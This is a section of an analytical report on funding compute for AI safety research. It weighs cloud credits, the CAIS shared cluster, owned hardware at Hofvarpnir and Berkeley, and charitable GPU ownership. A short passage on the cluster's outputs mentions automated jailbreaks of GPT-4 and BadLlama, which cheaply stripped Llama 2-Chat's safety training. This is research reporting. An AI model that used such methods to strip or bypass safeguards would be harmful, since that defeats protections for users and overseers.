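Credits for using a company's models are useful for a different kind of study. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examines how much latitude people and models have when they judge which of two answers is better. The paper thanks OpenAI for the GPT-4o credits that made the experiments possible. The project also had grants from Flemish, European and American public funders, so the credits covered only one of its expenses.

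Vendors also help individual labs outside any open programme. Harvard's Calmon Lab, which works on aligning language models, struggled to get enough H100s on the university's overcrowded cluster. IBM's *Accelerating AI safety research with a scalable cloud infrastructure* describes how the lab moved to two eight-GPU H100 servers on IBM's cloud. Within a week, the lab was training models without waiting and generating more than 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) per second.

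This is IBM's marketing, so it warrants some caution. IBM doesn't explain who paid, for how long, or on what terms, and the speed is hard to interpret without the size of the model. The claim that the queue disappeared is more believable, since the lab now had 16 GPUs to itself. Renting that many from Lambda, a specialist cloud, at $3.99 per GPU-hour would cost about $1,530 a day.

### What $100,000 in credits is worth

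Vendors usually count credits at list price, which few careful buyers would pay. A credit's cash value is the number of GPU-hours it buys at list price, multiplied by the hourly price the researcher would otherwise have paid.

At Amazon's price of $6.88 per H100-hour, $100,000 buys about 14,500 hours. The same hours cost about $58,000 at Lambda and about $39,100 on Runpod's Community Cloud, which charges $2.69 an hour and uses machines belonging to independent hosts. A dollar of Amazon credit is therefore worth between 39 and 58 cents, depending on how reliable the researcher needs the machines to be. All prices in the table are October 2026 list prices from IntuitionLabs.

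| $100,000 in credits with | List price per H100-hour | Hours it buys | Cash cost at Lambda ($3.99) | Cash cost at Runpod Community ($2.69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $6.88 | 14,535 | $58,000 | $39,100 |
| Oracle | $10.00 | 10,000 | $39,900 | $26,900 |
| Google | $11.06 | 9,042 | $36,100 | $24,300 |
| Microsoft Azure | $12.29 | 8,137 | $32,500 | $21,900 |

A funder choosing between $100,000 in Azure credits and $40,000 in cash should probably take the cash, at least if the grantee can find GPUs to rent. A large cloud's nodes may still come with faster networking or better support, and a lab that already keeps its data there wouldn't have to move it.

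The terms of a credit grant can matter more than its size. Google sells the same eight-GPU node for $4.79 per GPU-hour to customers who let it decide when the machine becomes available. If the vendor lets grantees spend their credits at that rate, $100,000 buys nearly 21,000 hours, and each dollar of credit is worth 83 cents instead of 36. Anyone negotiating credits should ask for that rate before a bigger balance.

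Credits also gain value when cheaper providers raise their prices and the vendor's list price stays the same. Azure has charged the same for its eight-GPU node since December 2023, while Lambda's price rose from $2.99 in 2025 to $3.99. A dollar of Azure credit now buys compute worth 32 cents at Lambda's prices, up from 24 cents. This gives credits a modest advantage over a fixed cash grant in a year like 2026, provided the vendor has machines available.

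The discount mostly disappears for closed models. A researcher whose experiment requires GPT-4o can't rent it from a cheaper provider, so $1,000 in OpenAI credits is worth close to $1,000 in cash. Tinker credits fall in between. The service fine-tunes open-weight models, and researchers could do the same on rented GPUs, but they would have to manage the machines themselves.

These values apply only if the lab spends all its credits. If it uses 70% of its Amazon balance, $100,000 in credits is worth about $41,000 in cash at Lambda's price.

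### Expiry, lock-in and unusable quotas

An expiry date matters most to small teams. At Amazon's list price, $100,000 keeps one eight-GPU node running for about 76 days. A team that needs the node half the time would take five months to spend the credits. It would lose about two-fifths of them if they expired after three months, but none if they expired after a year. Unused credits cost the vendor nothing once they expire, which makes it easier to offer a large nominal amount. A funder can prevent much of the loss by asking for the credits in instalments and letting each grantee choose when the expiry period starts.

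It is fair to say that vendors want lock-in. Pitt's scheme with Amazon aimed to "ease" researchers into the cloud and create a lasting relationship, according to Pitt's Center for Research Computing. But a lab that uses ordinary PyTorch on Nvidia GPUs can leave mostly by copying its files and paying the fee that many clouds charge for moving data out. Leaving is harder for labs that use TPUs. EleutherAI went through three codebases in its first year, partly because its suppliers had different chips. It still kept moving, which suggests that the real problem is the money and work needed to switch, not that labs get trapped.

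Unusable quotas are harder to deal with. A quota is permission to use up to a certain number of chips, and Google doesn't necessarily reserve those chips. In *Availability of TPUv3 for TRC participants*, gzhu06 had used TRC happily for months before every request for a large group of TPUs started returning "no capacity". In *Cloud TPU allocation time*, Avyukth had been queuing for a v4-32 for about 12 hours. Forum posts come from people with problems, so they don't show how often this happens, but a student with a 30-day quota loses part of it with each day spent waiting.

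Some requests fail for reasons unrelated to supply. For example, a new Google Cloud project can normally use only eight external internet addresses in a region, so a request for 16 host machines fails until the user changes the network settings.

When a vendor grants a quota but has no machines available, the best remedy is to ask it to reserve specific machines for fixed dates, which is roughly what the Calmon Lab seems to have had. Vendors will agree to this less readily, because they can't sell a reserved machine to anybody else. In return, a funder might reasonably accept half the face value in credits.

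### Depending on the vendor's goodwill

A vendor can end a free programme whenever it likes. If TRC has closed, InstaDeep can presumably afford to rent GPUs, but a two-person safety nonprofit that had built its research around free TPUs might have to abandon a project halfway.

The usual reply is that free compute is still worth having while it lasts. This seems right for work that can stop early without wasting what came before. Credits suit 50 small experiments, for example, because the first 30 are still useful if the credits run out. They are less suitable for a single long training run, unless the vendor has promised the machines in writing or the funder keeps enough cash aside to finish elsewhere. Having several suppliers also helped EleutherAI, which could fall back on TPUs while it waited for CoreWeave.

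Independence is the more serious worry for safety research. Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that a model's developers shouldn't be the ones "to control who can do what studies". A company that grants credits for its own models gains some of that control. It can favour proposals that sound harmless, and a researcher who hopes for a second round of credits has a reason to be gentle about the results of the first. This can affect what people choose to study even if the company never threatens anyone.

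Cash only partly solves the problem, because a company can also close a paying customer's account. Cloud credits create less of a conflict of interest when the research is on another company's model, but the big cloud providers are rarely neutral. Google makes its own models and has agreed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, so a researcher who uses free Google TPUs to look for faults in Claude is relying on one of Anthropic's largest backers.

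A funder can reduce the vendor's influence over individual projects by negotiating one large block of credits and choosing the projects without the vendor's approval. The vendor could still refuse to renew the block, but it couldn't punish one project for a paper it disliked without cutting off all the others. For a study meant to find fault with a particular company's model, the funder would do better to pay for access in cash.

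## The case for a shared cluster on rented machines

A group that joins a shared cluster gets GPUs, a fast network and technical help without having to arrange any of them. The best-documented cluster for AI safety is the one CAIS opened in February 2023. Steven Basart, CAIS's research and development lead, argued for it in *Center for AI Safety*, a customer story by WEKA, which sells CAIS its storage software. Basart thought it better to "pool resources into one computing infrastructure" than to have each researcher spend millions on hardware. Few researchers would know how to build a cluster, and universities often lack the space and electrical power for one.

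Comparing a shared cluster with spending millions on hardware overstates its savings, because most small safety groups were never going to buy that much. Their real alternative was to rent a node or two for a few weeks. Pooling saves less compared with that, but it still lets one team do the engineering for everybody and lets a group use a lot of GPUs for a short time.

The second advantage matters because research groups rarely want the same number of GPUs all year round. In 2023, CAIS had 63 projects and, according to its tax filing, 256 GPUs, or about four per project. That is no more than the typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey could already use. But in a pool, a group could use 64 GPUs for one week and none for the next 15, and still average four, as long as the other groups needed large numbers of GPUs at different times.

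### How CAIS set it up

CAIS rents its servers from Oracle, a database company that also runs a large cloud. The servers are "bare metal", meaning that the customer gets the whole machine and installs its own software. Oracle's *Accelerate AI with OCI Supercluster* lists the 80-gigabyte A100, the version CAIS uses, in servers with eight GPUs each, so 256 GPUs fill 32 servers and 80 GPUs fill ten.

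One of these servers has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, which is plenty to run a model with 70 billion parameters. Running the model takes two bytes of memory per parameter, but training it commonly takes about 16, because the GPUs must also store a correction for each parameter and a running record of earlier corrections. At that rate, training needs 1,120 gigabytes, which requires at least two servers.

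Servers that train one model together have to exchange results after every step, and their GPUs are idle during the exchange. CAIS's network carries 1,600 gigabits per second between servers, so it can transfer 140 gigabytes of model weights in 0.7 seconds. A 10-gigabit connection would take almost two minutes. A researcher who rents two separate servers from a cheap provider may well get the slower connection, so a cluster is most useful for experiments that don't fit on one server.

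Users share the machines through Slurm, an open-source program that queues jobs and starts them as GPUs become free. According to *Running jobs*, in the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) user guide, a job's place in the queue depends on its size, how long it has waited and how much compute the group has used recently. The mix of research helps to fill the machines. Some users run reinforcement learning experiments with many small simulations that each need only one GPU, while others need several GPUs at once for work on large language models. CAIS also employs staff to help users, which a cash grant for GPUs doesn't normally pay for.

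According to the Center for AI Safety's *Getting Started*, a new user needs a professor or other lead researcher to contact the cluster's administrators, who then approve the user. In its application form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, CAIS invited others to apply too, but warned that because capacity was limited, the form was "primarily for professors". Like most vendors' credit programmes, the cluster was therefore less useful to independent researchers.

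### The storage problem

CAIS's engineers soon had storage problems. The details come from WEKA, which sold CAIS the solution, so its improvement figures are partly advertising.

CAIS started with Oracle's standard file service because it was easy to set up. Training a language model can involve reading millions of separate files, and the system has to look up where each file is before reading it. The file service couldn't keep up with these lookups, which slowed researchers' jobs. To avoid this, CAIS copied popular datasets onto every server, which used more storage.

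Researchers also kept several copies of the same data, and CAIS had set no limit on how much each of them could store. During one training run, somebody unexpectedly generated 50 terabytes of synthetic data, which takes up as much space as about 350 copies of a 70-billion-parameter model. CAIS and its donors paid for the storage, whereas a group renting its own machines would have seen the charge on its own bill.

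The solution used the fast solid-state drives in the servers CAIS was already renting. Basart said 70% of the drives' capacity was going unused. CAIS considered Lustre, a free file system for large clusters, but decided it would be too much work to run. It instead used WEKA's software to join the drives in all the servers into one shared store, so the only new cost was the software licence. CAIS also gave researchers storage quotas. WEKA reports that storage costs fell by 90% and that storage became about five times as fast.

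WEKA also credits its software with increasing the number of people using the cluster from an average of 30 to more than 200. Faster storage probably helped, but CAIS was admitting new groups at the time, so the number would have grown anyway. Another WEKA page, *Meet Center for AI Safety*, puts the heading "Increased GPU Utilization" above a figure about the drives. CAIS doesn't report GPU utilization in its annual reviews, so outsiders can't tell how many of the GPU-hours it paid for went unused.

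The episode is still decent evidence for pooling. CAIS's staff solved the problem once, and every group benefited. If 63 projects had each rented their own machines, the ones with large datasets would have needed their own solutions, and some would probably have put up with slow jobs. Many of the smaller projects would never have had the problem, though, and part of it came from putting so many people on one system.

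### Running a cluster is different from owning one

On its application form, CAIS wrote that it had "set up a compute cluster of 256 A100 GPUs", which it rents from Oracle. Oracle owns and houses the servers, pays for the electricity, and bears the loss in value as the chips age. CAIS chooses the users and runs the queue, the storage and the help desk.

Renting made it easier to start, because CAIS didn't have to find a building or pay for 32 servers in advance. At Khandelwal and colleagues' price of a little under $200,000 each, the servers would have cost about $6 million. Renting also makes it easier to shrink. CAIS has since gone from 256 GPUs to 80 without having to sell 176 used A100s, and Oracle bears the risk of those GPUs losing value.

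But a cluster on rented machines lasts only as long as somebody pays the rent. If donors leave, an operator that owns its GPUs keeps them and needs money only for electricity, space, repairs and staff, whereas one that rents loses its machines. The renter therefore depends on its donors much as EleutherAI depended on its suppliers. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a summary of tax filings, records $13.0 million in grants to CAIS in 2023 and 2024, about 70% of it from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The money was for CAIS as a whole, and the summary doesn't show how much was spent on the cluster.

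Because CAIS pays Oracle for the machines, Oracle has no say in which projects run and can't end the arrangement at will, the way Google can end access to free TPUs.

In principle, a renter can also move to newer chips when its contract ends. Oracle rents out H100s, H200s and B200s, but in November 2026 CAIS still listed only A100s. These remain useful for experiments on small and medium-sized models. But a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so just running it without compression would occupy four of the cluster's ten servers.

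### Who used it and what they produced

By November 2023, nine months after the launch, about 200 people had used the cluster for 63 projects and produced 32 papers, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #28* (2023). Papers came much faster in the second year, while growth in the number of users slowed. *AISN #45* (2024) reports around 350 researchers and 109 papers over the cluster's lifetime, including 77 from 2024.

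| Date of CAIS's figures | A100s | Researchers | Papers to date | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 256 | about 200 | 32 | not given |
| End of 2024 | not given | about 350 | 109 | more than 4,000 |
| November 2026 | 80 | more than 150 active | about 100 | more than 2,500 |

The last row comes from *CAIS Compute Cluster*, the Center for AI Safety's current page for the programme. A running total of papers can't fall, and citation counts hardly ever do, so CAIS has probably updated some of the numbers on that page but not others. This makes it hard to date the figure of 150 active researchers. If that figure is current, the cluster has about one GPU for every two active researchers.

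Some of the papers have been very influential. One showed how to automatically generate text that bypassed the safety guardrails on GPT-4 and other models. Another introduced HarmBench, a standard set of tests for such attacks, which the American and British AI safety institutes used to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. A third described the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on text saying that A is B fails to infer that B is A.

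The total of 109 papers is a weak measure of what the cluster added. CAIS counts its own research, though it would presumably have found GPUs for its own staff anyway. Its current page lists more than 50 papers, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, is an author of at least six. The list also includes work only loosely connected to AI safety, such as a method for detecting Android malware and a new design for image-recognition models. The totals cover unpublished work too, as the tax filing counts 36 papers for 2023 that were "under review or published".

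Some of the projects didn't need a cluster. BadLlama removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 13B, a Meta model, so that the model refused fewer than 1% of harmful requests. The paper estimated the necessary budget at a few hundred dollars. A small cash grant would have covered that, though the experiments leading up to the result may have cost much more.

Several funders can also count the same paper. GENIES, the benchmark for which Joshua Clymer received $1,500 from the Long-Term Future Fund, is on CAIS's list as well, so the grant probably didn't pay for all the compute behind it. *InT* (2026) is a more recent paper on how language models can learn from their own reasoning mistakes. Its acknowledgements list three sources of compute (a public supercomputer in Illinois, a cluster at Carnegie Mellon University and Google's TRC) and three sources of money, including Open Philanthropy.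 Each compute provider could count the paper as its own output, and the acknowledgements don't show which of them the work depended on.

A better measure would be the GPU-hours used for each paper and what the group would have done without them. CAIS could get the hours from Slurm, which can record every job.

### What a GPU-hour cost

CAIS spent $2.8 million on the cluster in 2023, according to *Center for AI Safety Inc* in the nonprofit database Impala. The entry reproduces the programme descriptions from CAIS's tax filing but rounds the amount. Dividing that amount by the GPU-hours available gives a rough cost per GPU-hour.

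If all 256 GPUs ran from the start of February to the end of December (8,016 hours), CAIS had about 2.05 million GPU-hours, at a cost of $1.36 each. The filing gives 256 as the size of the cluster, but WEKA mentions "an initial 10-node cluster", which would be 80 GPUs, and doesn't say when, or whether, CAIS added the rest. WEKA may only have meant that CAIS installed the software on ten servers first. If CAIS had only 80 GPUs over the same period, each GPU-hour would have cost $4.37.

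| GPUs running, February to December 2023 | Available GPU-hours | Cost per available GPU-hour | Cost per used GPU-hour at 70% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 throughout | 2,052,000 | $1.36 | $1.95 |
| 80 until the end of July, then 256 | 1,288,000 | $2.17 | $3.11 |
| 80 throughout | 641,000 | $4.37 | $6.24 |

The middle row and the 70% are illustrations. All three rows assume that the cluster opened on 1 February and that the $2.8 million paid for those 11 months and nothing else. CAIS gives only the month of the launch, and an opening on the last day of February would raise the lowest figure to $1.48. Nonprofits normally report a programme's whole cost in these filings, so the total probably also includes support staff and storage, in which case the rent on the GPUs alone was lower.

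The true figure is probably nearer to $1.36 than to $4.37, because the filing gives both the cost and the number of GPUs. For comparison, Khandelwal and colleagues' price for reserving an eight-A100 Amazon server for five years works out to about $1.86 per GPU-hour. If CAIS paid $1.36 with staff and storage included, it got a very good deal that no researcher with a $10,000 grant could have negotiated.

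Whether cash would have bought more depends on how many of the cluster's available hours researchers used. If they could have rented A100s on demand for $2 per GPU-hour, the cluster, at $1.36 per available hour, was cheaper only if jobs filled more than 68% of its time. If the on-demand price was $4, the threshold was 34%. At $4.37 per available hour, the cluster would have cost more than renting at either price, even with every GPU busy.

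The spending comes to about $44,000 for each of the 63 projects, over four times Scott Viteri's grant for a year of compute. On average, then, CAIS was supporting much larger experiments than a typical small grant does, though a few large projects may have used most of the GPU time, as often happens on shared machines. The spending comes to about $87,500 for each of the 32 papers, but this overstates the cost of a paper because many projects from 2023 must have led to papers in 2024, when the total more than tripled.

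### What the user survey shows

The best direct evidence that researchers needed the cluster is CAIS's own survey of its users in 2023. Of the labs that responded, 70% said their project "would not have been possible in its current scope" without the cluster, and the other 30% said it had significantly sped up their research.

CAIS's newsletter doesn't give the number of labs that responded, and percentages of exactly 70 and 30 could come from as few as ten. The tax filing, as Impala reproduces it, gives the same percentages but refers to researchers, not labs. If each researcher counted separately, a few large labs could have determined the result, since one lab could supply 20 responses.

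Everyone who responded to the survey had already received free GPUs, and many presumably hoped to keep using them, so even honest respondents had a reason to be generous. The survey covered only users, which left out groups that CAIS had turned away or that gave up because of the queue. CAIS also doesn't say whether respondents could choose a less flattering answer, such as that the cluster had made little difference.

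The bigger problem is that the question seems to have been whether the project could have gone ahead if CAIS had offered no cluster and nothing in its place, while a funder has to choose between a cluster and some other way of spending $2.8 million. A lab could truthfully say that its project was impossible without the cluster and still have preferred $44,000 in cash. Being unable to run a project "in its current scope" could also mean anything from dropping the whole experiment to testing three models instead of five.

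The survey makes it very likely that free GPUs let many labs do more than they otherwise could have. This fits with Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, in which few academics had any budget for cloud computing. But the first survey doesn't show that a shared cluster was a better way to supply those GPUs than cash or credits.

CAIS could find out fairly cheaply. It could ask each lab what it would have done with the same amount in cash, and whether it could find GPUs to rent at the time. It could also compare the labs it admitted with similar labs that applied when the cluster was full. If the second group published equally ambitious experiments a year later, most of them must have found compute elsewhere.

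### How access narrowed

CAIS has gradually closed the cluster to new outside users. In February 2025 Schmidt Sciences chose the first 27 projects for a $10 million safety programme and offered them computing support from CAIS (*New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research*, 2025). One was Daniel Kang's project at the University of Illinois to measure how well AI agents can carry out complex cyberattacks. By September 2025, new outside users could get access only through a Schmidt safety grant. By May 2026 CAIS had cut the cluster to 80 GPUs and stopped taking new outside applications, and both were still the case in November.

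CAIS's application form states that it isn't accepting applications for its cluster. CAIS gives no reason on the form or its cluster page. It hasn't abandoned the programme, since the cluster still features on its home page. The form still describes 256 GPUs.

Schmidt Sciences has begun to offer computing time under its own name. Its 2026 call, as quoted by Granted AI, made the offer "subject to availability and terms", so the option to take money instead is useful to researchers who have a deadline and can't risk a long queue.

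The history of the CAIS cluster shows the risk to a new research group of depending on one operator. A doctoral student who started in early 2023 and planned four years of experiments on the cluster would have seen it lose more than two-thirds of its GPUs before finishing, and a student who started in 2026 couldn't have joined. Cash also runs out, but the recipient knows the amount from the start and can plan accordingly.

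An operator that does its own research also has a conflict of interest when capacity is short. CAIS's staff and outside groups both need the cluster's GPUs, and CAIS decides how to divide them. It may divide them fairly, but it doesn't publish how many GPU-hours each side gets. A funder that pays for a shared cluster could ask for those figures every quarter, along with utilization and waiting times. The funder could also reserve a fixed share for outside users and commit enough money for the operator to give them a year's notice before any cut.

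## The case for owning the hardware

A lab that owns its GPUs can keep using them whatever happens to rental prices, and no provider can take them back. When the price of renting H100s rose through 2026, a lab that had bought its own the year before still paid only for electricity, space, repairs and staff.

Owned GPUs also remain usable after the grant that paid for them ends, so a lab can use them on later projects for little more than their running costs. For labs with irregular funding, this is probably the best argument for owning hardware. If Ethan Perez's projects had owned a server in 2023, they could have continued some of their experiments even if the second payment had never come. An owned cluster, like a rented one, can also serve many people. Stanford's *From the lab* describes Marlowe, a cluster the university built with 248 H100s, which more than 190 research groups use.

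An owner can sell the machines later. If a lab buys an eight-GPU server for $200,000 and sells it three years later for, say, $50,000, the hardware has cost it a net $150,000. Used prices tend to fall when better chips come out and rise when GPU rental prices rise. The machines are therefore worth most in a shortage, when the lab would least want to sell them.

Finally, an owner decides what software runs on the machine, who can log in, and whether the machine connects to the internet. This control matters to a lab that studies, for example, a model with its safety training removed. But a lab can get most of it by renting bare-metal servers, as CAIS does. Ownership mainly adds physical control, so the lab can lock the room and keep the disks.

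All these advantages go to the owner, who may not be the researcher. If a foundation owns the GPUs, a lab that uses them can still lose access when the foundation changes its plans. The case for ownership is therefore strongest when the lab itself owns the machines.

### How Hofvarpnir Studios built its cluster

Hofvarpnir Studios, AI safety's best-known attempt at owning hardware, began with one gaming card. Shauna Kravec, a machine-learning researcher, had bought an Nvidia 3090, mostly to play a video game. Some friends who worked on AI safety were struggling to get compute at their own labs, so Kravec let them log in to the home desktop remotely. Kravec and Nova DasSarma, an infrastructure engineer, thought it was ridiculous that no organisation was doing this, so they started one. They named it after a fictional company that builds a runaway AI. DasSarma told this story to the careers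 charity 80,000 Hours in June 2022.

Their first grant was $50,000 in 2021 from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that support the effective altruism community. *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021) lists the grant as money for compute infrastructure and for helping safety researchers run experiments. Buck Shlegeris, who evaluated the application, wrote that the pair had set up a GPU cluster and that its users seemed to find it valuable. He had also worked with Kravec before and been impressed. Like the Long-Term Future Fund's small grants, the decision rested mostly on a judgement about the applicants.

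Fifty thousand dollars would have bought little hardware. DasSarma put the price of an A100 at about $24,000 in 2022, so the money would have paid for two, with $2,000 left for the rest of the computer. It would have bought more cards of a cheaper model, though with less memory each.

DasSarma thought they had made "a pretty big mistake" in how they spent the money by buying the components separately and assembling the machines themselves. DasSarma was used to running personal systems in people's basements, where this approach is cheap, but in a data centre it led to one problem after another. For example, one rack was a centimetre narrower than advertised, so a server didn't fit until they took off its faceplate. For later expansions they went to an integrator, a company that sells finished servers, where they could simply order four more of the same unit. This cost more but saved time,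 which was very short.

Other decisions were harder to undo. A network switch can carry only so much traffic, so the buyer has to guess how far the cluster will grow and pay for a bigger switch in advance. Space for the servers also turned out to be a large expense. When compute is rented, the cloud company handles both the network and the space.

Hofvarpnir also tried to make better use of GPUs that labs already owned. DasSarma guessed that a lab might use its GPUs only half the time, and wrote software to send jobs to whichever site had idle ones. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who works on AI safety, could then run a large batch of experiments partly on machines at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), also at Berkeley, when CHAI wasn't using them. This was a cheap way to get more out of owned hardware, but it suited many small runs much better than one large training run,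 because the sites had different machines and slow connections between them. DasSarma, who also worked at Anthropic, found the job there easier in some ways because Anthropic's machines were all the same.

By June 2022, Hofvarpnir was also working with researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. It accepted only people who worked entirely on safety and had already published safety research, because it didn't feel able to judge less clear cases. Existing users helped decide who else could join. DasSarma thought the cluster would be most useful just before conference deadlines, when Amazon's eight-A100 servers tended to be unavailable. An owned cluster is busy then too, but its users compete only with each other for machines.

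The weakest part of the plan was staffing. Kravec and DasSarma both had full-time jobs elsewhere, and in June 2022 they were trying to hire one junior engineer to support the cluster. They hoped such jobs would bring more infrastructure engineers into AI safety, which was a reasonable aim. But a junior engineer would have had to maintain mismatched machines at several sites with only part-time help from the two of them.

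The people who ran the cluster had full control of the machines, so they were also fully responsible for securing them. DasSarma described working at an earlier employer, a US government biotechnology centre, on an operating-system upgrade that broke the system for looking up users. DasSarma spent several months on the problem and left without solving it. Three people running a cluster don't have time for many problems like that.

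### What Open Philanthropy paid for at Berkeley

In March 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended a much larger grant to Hofvarpnir for a cluster that Steinhardt's lab and CHAI would use (Good Ventures, *Hofvarpnir Studios — Compute Cluster for AI Safety Research*, 2022). Three years later it recommended another grant for compute for Steinhardt's lab, this time to UC Berkeley (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*, 2025).

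| | March 2022 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Hofvarpnir Studios | University of California, Berkeley |
| Amount | $1,443,540 | $2,587,634 |
| Period | Three years | Three years |
| Average per year | $481,180 | $862,545 |
| Purpose | To create and maintain a compute cluster | To support Steinhardt's lab in purchasing compute |
| Expected users | Steinhardt's lab and CHAI | Steinhardt, his graduate students and Berkeley affiliates |

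The first grant almost certainly paid at least partly for machines, because DasSarma described it as helping Hofvarpnir to expand, and Hofvarpnir was expanding by ordering servers. About 60 A100s at $24,000 each would have used up the whole grant, leaving nothing for servers, space or staff, so if Hofvarpnir bought that model, it presumably bought fewer.

Open Philanthropy didn't specify whether the second grant was for buying machines or renting them, and "purchasing compute" can mean either. A three-year grant would suit renting, but the Hofvarpnir grant also ran for three years. Berkeley had a reason to prefer buying servers if it followed the usual American rules on overhead. The lab may also have done both.

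Whether the lab rented or bought its hardware would have made a large difference in 2026. At $2 per GPU-hour, $862,545 would rent about 49 GPUs all year, but at $4 it would rent only about 25. If the lab had bought servers in 2025, the rise in rents would have cost it nothing, and its machines would have become more valuable.

Open Philanthropy gave no reason for changing the recipient, so the change doesn't show that it had given up on ownership. For example, the lab may have become big enough to manage its own compute, or Hofvarpnir's founders may have had no time to run a larger cluster. Even if the lab did switch to renting, it may have done so to avoid maintaining machines, which wouldn't mean the machines had been a bad purchase.

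Owning a cluster didn't end the lab's need for compute funding. The second grant came just as the first was due to run out and was 79% larger. GPUs from 2022 would have been about three years old by then, and Nvidia had released several better models. A funder that buys hardware for a lab should therefore expect another request in about three years, though the old machines may still be useful for smaller experiments.

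### The "Just Compute" proposal

Tyler John's *Just Compute*, a short forum post, proposed doing this for the whole field on a far larger scale. A new American charity would raise billions of dollars, buy the latest chips, and give academics and nonprofits time on them through a simple application process. It would support work on AI safety, AI ethics and AI for science. Good researchers could then work on socially useful projects without joining a leading AI company to get compute.

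John also thought the idea would be easy to sell. Donors could earmark money for the research they liked, and the charity might keep a compulsory share for whatever it considered most important. One commenter objected that donors would rather fund their favourite research than a mixture. Another reply was that most major donors lack the time or expertise to vet research, so they prefer to delegate it. The second view seems closer to how AI safety funding works, since much of it passes through Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

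A more unusual argument, that the charity would slow the leading AI companies by buying chips they wanted, seems weak. At roughly $21,000 per GPU, a bulk price from 2023, a billion dollars would buy only about 48,000 GPUs. Nvidia would also have a billion dollars in extra sales and a reason to make more chips. In the meantime, some of the buyers who missed out would be universities and small companies, because the largest customers are best placed to secure their orders.

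The toughest question in the replies was why one organisation should both run a data centre and choose research projects, which are very different jobs. The commenter also made the usual argument for cash, asking why a researcher would prefer credits on the charity's own cloud to dollars, which can pay for any cloud or for something else entirely. John wasn't worried that academics might prefer to spend the money on other things, because specialising in compute would make the charity efficient to run and easy to explain to donors. His answer was only partly convincing, because those benefits help the charity more than the researcher.

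A better answer was that GPU time might be underpriced. If AI systems soon become able to do valuable scientific research themselves, demand for GPUs to run them could make GPU time much more expensive. A fixed balance of ordinary credits would then buy fewer hours, but a charity that owned chips would have as many as before. The commenter who made this point thought there might be cleverer ways to make the same bet. For instance, a foundation could buy Nvidia shares and sell them to pay for rentals if prices rose. But shares can fall for reasons unrelated to rental prices, and the money doesn't help if providers have no GPUs to rent out. Owning chips avoids both risks, as long as the chips don't become obsolete first.

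John conceded that operating a data centre probably didn't make sense and was "likely way too much overhead". He had proposed it because he wanted a reliable supply of compute and wanted to take chips from the leading companies instead of displacing other cloud customers.

Owning GPUs doesn't require owning a data centre. Under an arrangement called colocation, an owner puts its servers in somebody else's building and pays for space, power and cooling. Hofvarpnir did this, buying its machines and renting space for them. Colocation avoids the expense of a building, but the owner still has to choose the hardware, replace broken parts and support the users. Hofvarpnir's experience suggests that this is a lot of work for a small charity.

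### GPUs owned by large foundations

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI), the philanthropy of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, has come closer to John's idea than anyone in AI safety has. It paid for and built a cluster of 1,024 H100s for nonprofit research in the life sciences. Its call for outside proposals, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *AI Computing GPU RFA*, opened in January 2025 and closed that May.

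CZI offered time on the GPUs but no cash. Applicants had to request at least 96 GPUs for a project of no more than a year, and had to be aiming to build a model too large for an ordinary university's resources. CZI gave priority to work on "virtual cells", AI models of how living cells behave.

Running even the smallest award's 96 GPUs for a full year comes to about 841,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $1.68 million at $2 each, more than Open Philanthropy gave Hofvarpnir for three years. But the cluster has room for only ten projects of that size at once, so CZI could help very few groups. Recipients also needed engineers who could already use 96 GPUs efficiently, and the award didn't pay for any. EleutherAI had a similar problem when it had plenty of donated compute but couldn't pay its volunteers.

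Because CZI owned the machines, it could set them aside for experiments that hardly any university could run, regardless of what commercial customers would have paid. The researchers had less security, because an award lasted a year at most and CZI reserved the right to stop taking applications at any time.

Voltage Park, a cloud company wholly owned by a nonprofit called the Navigation Fund, was a much larger and stranger case of charitable ownership. Headlines called the company itself a nonprofit. w.media's *Nonprofit purchases $500 million of AI data center chips* (2023) reported that in October 2023 Voltage Park announced it had bought 24,000 H100s for around $500 million and planned to install them in Texas, Virginia and Washington. Silicon UK's *Nonprofit Plans To Lease 24,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs For AI* reported that the fund, founded by cryptocurrency billionaire Jed McCaleb, would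 receive any profit.

Voltage Park sold its GPU time instead of giving it away. *More Cloud GPUs on the Way* reported that it initially charged startups and researchers $1.89 an hour, and warned that nonprofit status can be "a prelude to for-profit business". Before its merger in 2026, Voltage Park was advertising 36,000 GPUs, with H100s from $1.99 an hour and no long-term contract. At that rate, a safety researcher with $10,000 could have bought about 5,000 H100-hours without needing a committee's approval, compared with about 2,500 at Lambda's October 2026 price.

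Anyone else could have bought them too. Voltage Park advertised leading AI labs and fast-growing startups among its customers, so the Navigation Fund's money increased the compute available to the kind of company that John wanted to slow down. Voltage Park also did some work specifically for researchers. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced that the company would contribute computing and expert help to the foundation's programme for academics.

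A charity no longer owns all of Voltage Park. On 21 January 2026 the company completed a merger with Lightning AI, which makes software for building and running AI models, and the two now operate under Lightning's name (Cooley's *Lightning AI and Voltage Park Complete Merger*, 2026). Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented Voltage Park, reports that the combined business is worth over $2.5 billion. The Navigation Fund was to keep a "significant stake", and its original grant to Voltage Park was $900 million, according to ChainCatcher's *Lightning AI merges with Voltage Park, supported by Ripple co-founders* (2026), which relays a report by Forbes.

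The fund may have profited from the merger, but nobody has published the size of its stake, and the $2.5 billion includes Lightning's software business. The deal is therefore a poor guide to what a lab could get for eight used A100s. It is better evidence that a funder's control over hardware may not last. A charity bought tens of thousands of GPUs, and a little over two years later they belonged to a company with other shareholders. A safety funder that wants its machines to stay available to researchers would have to write that into the terms of the purchase, or give the machines to a lab that will use them.

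### Which of these advantages need scale

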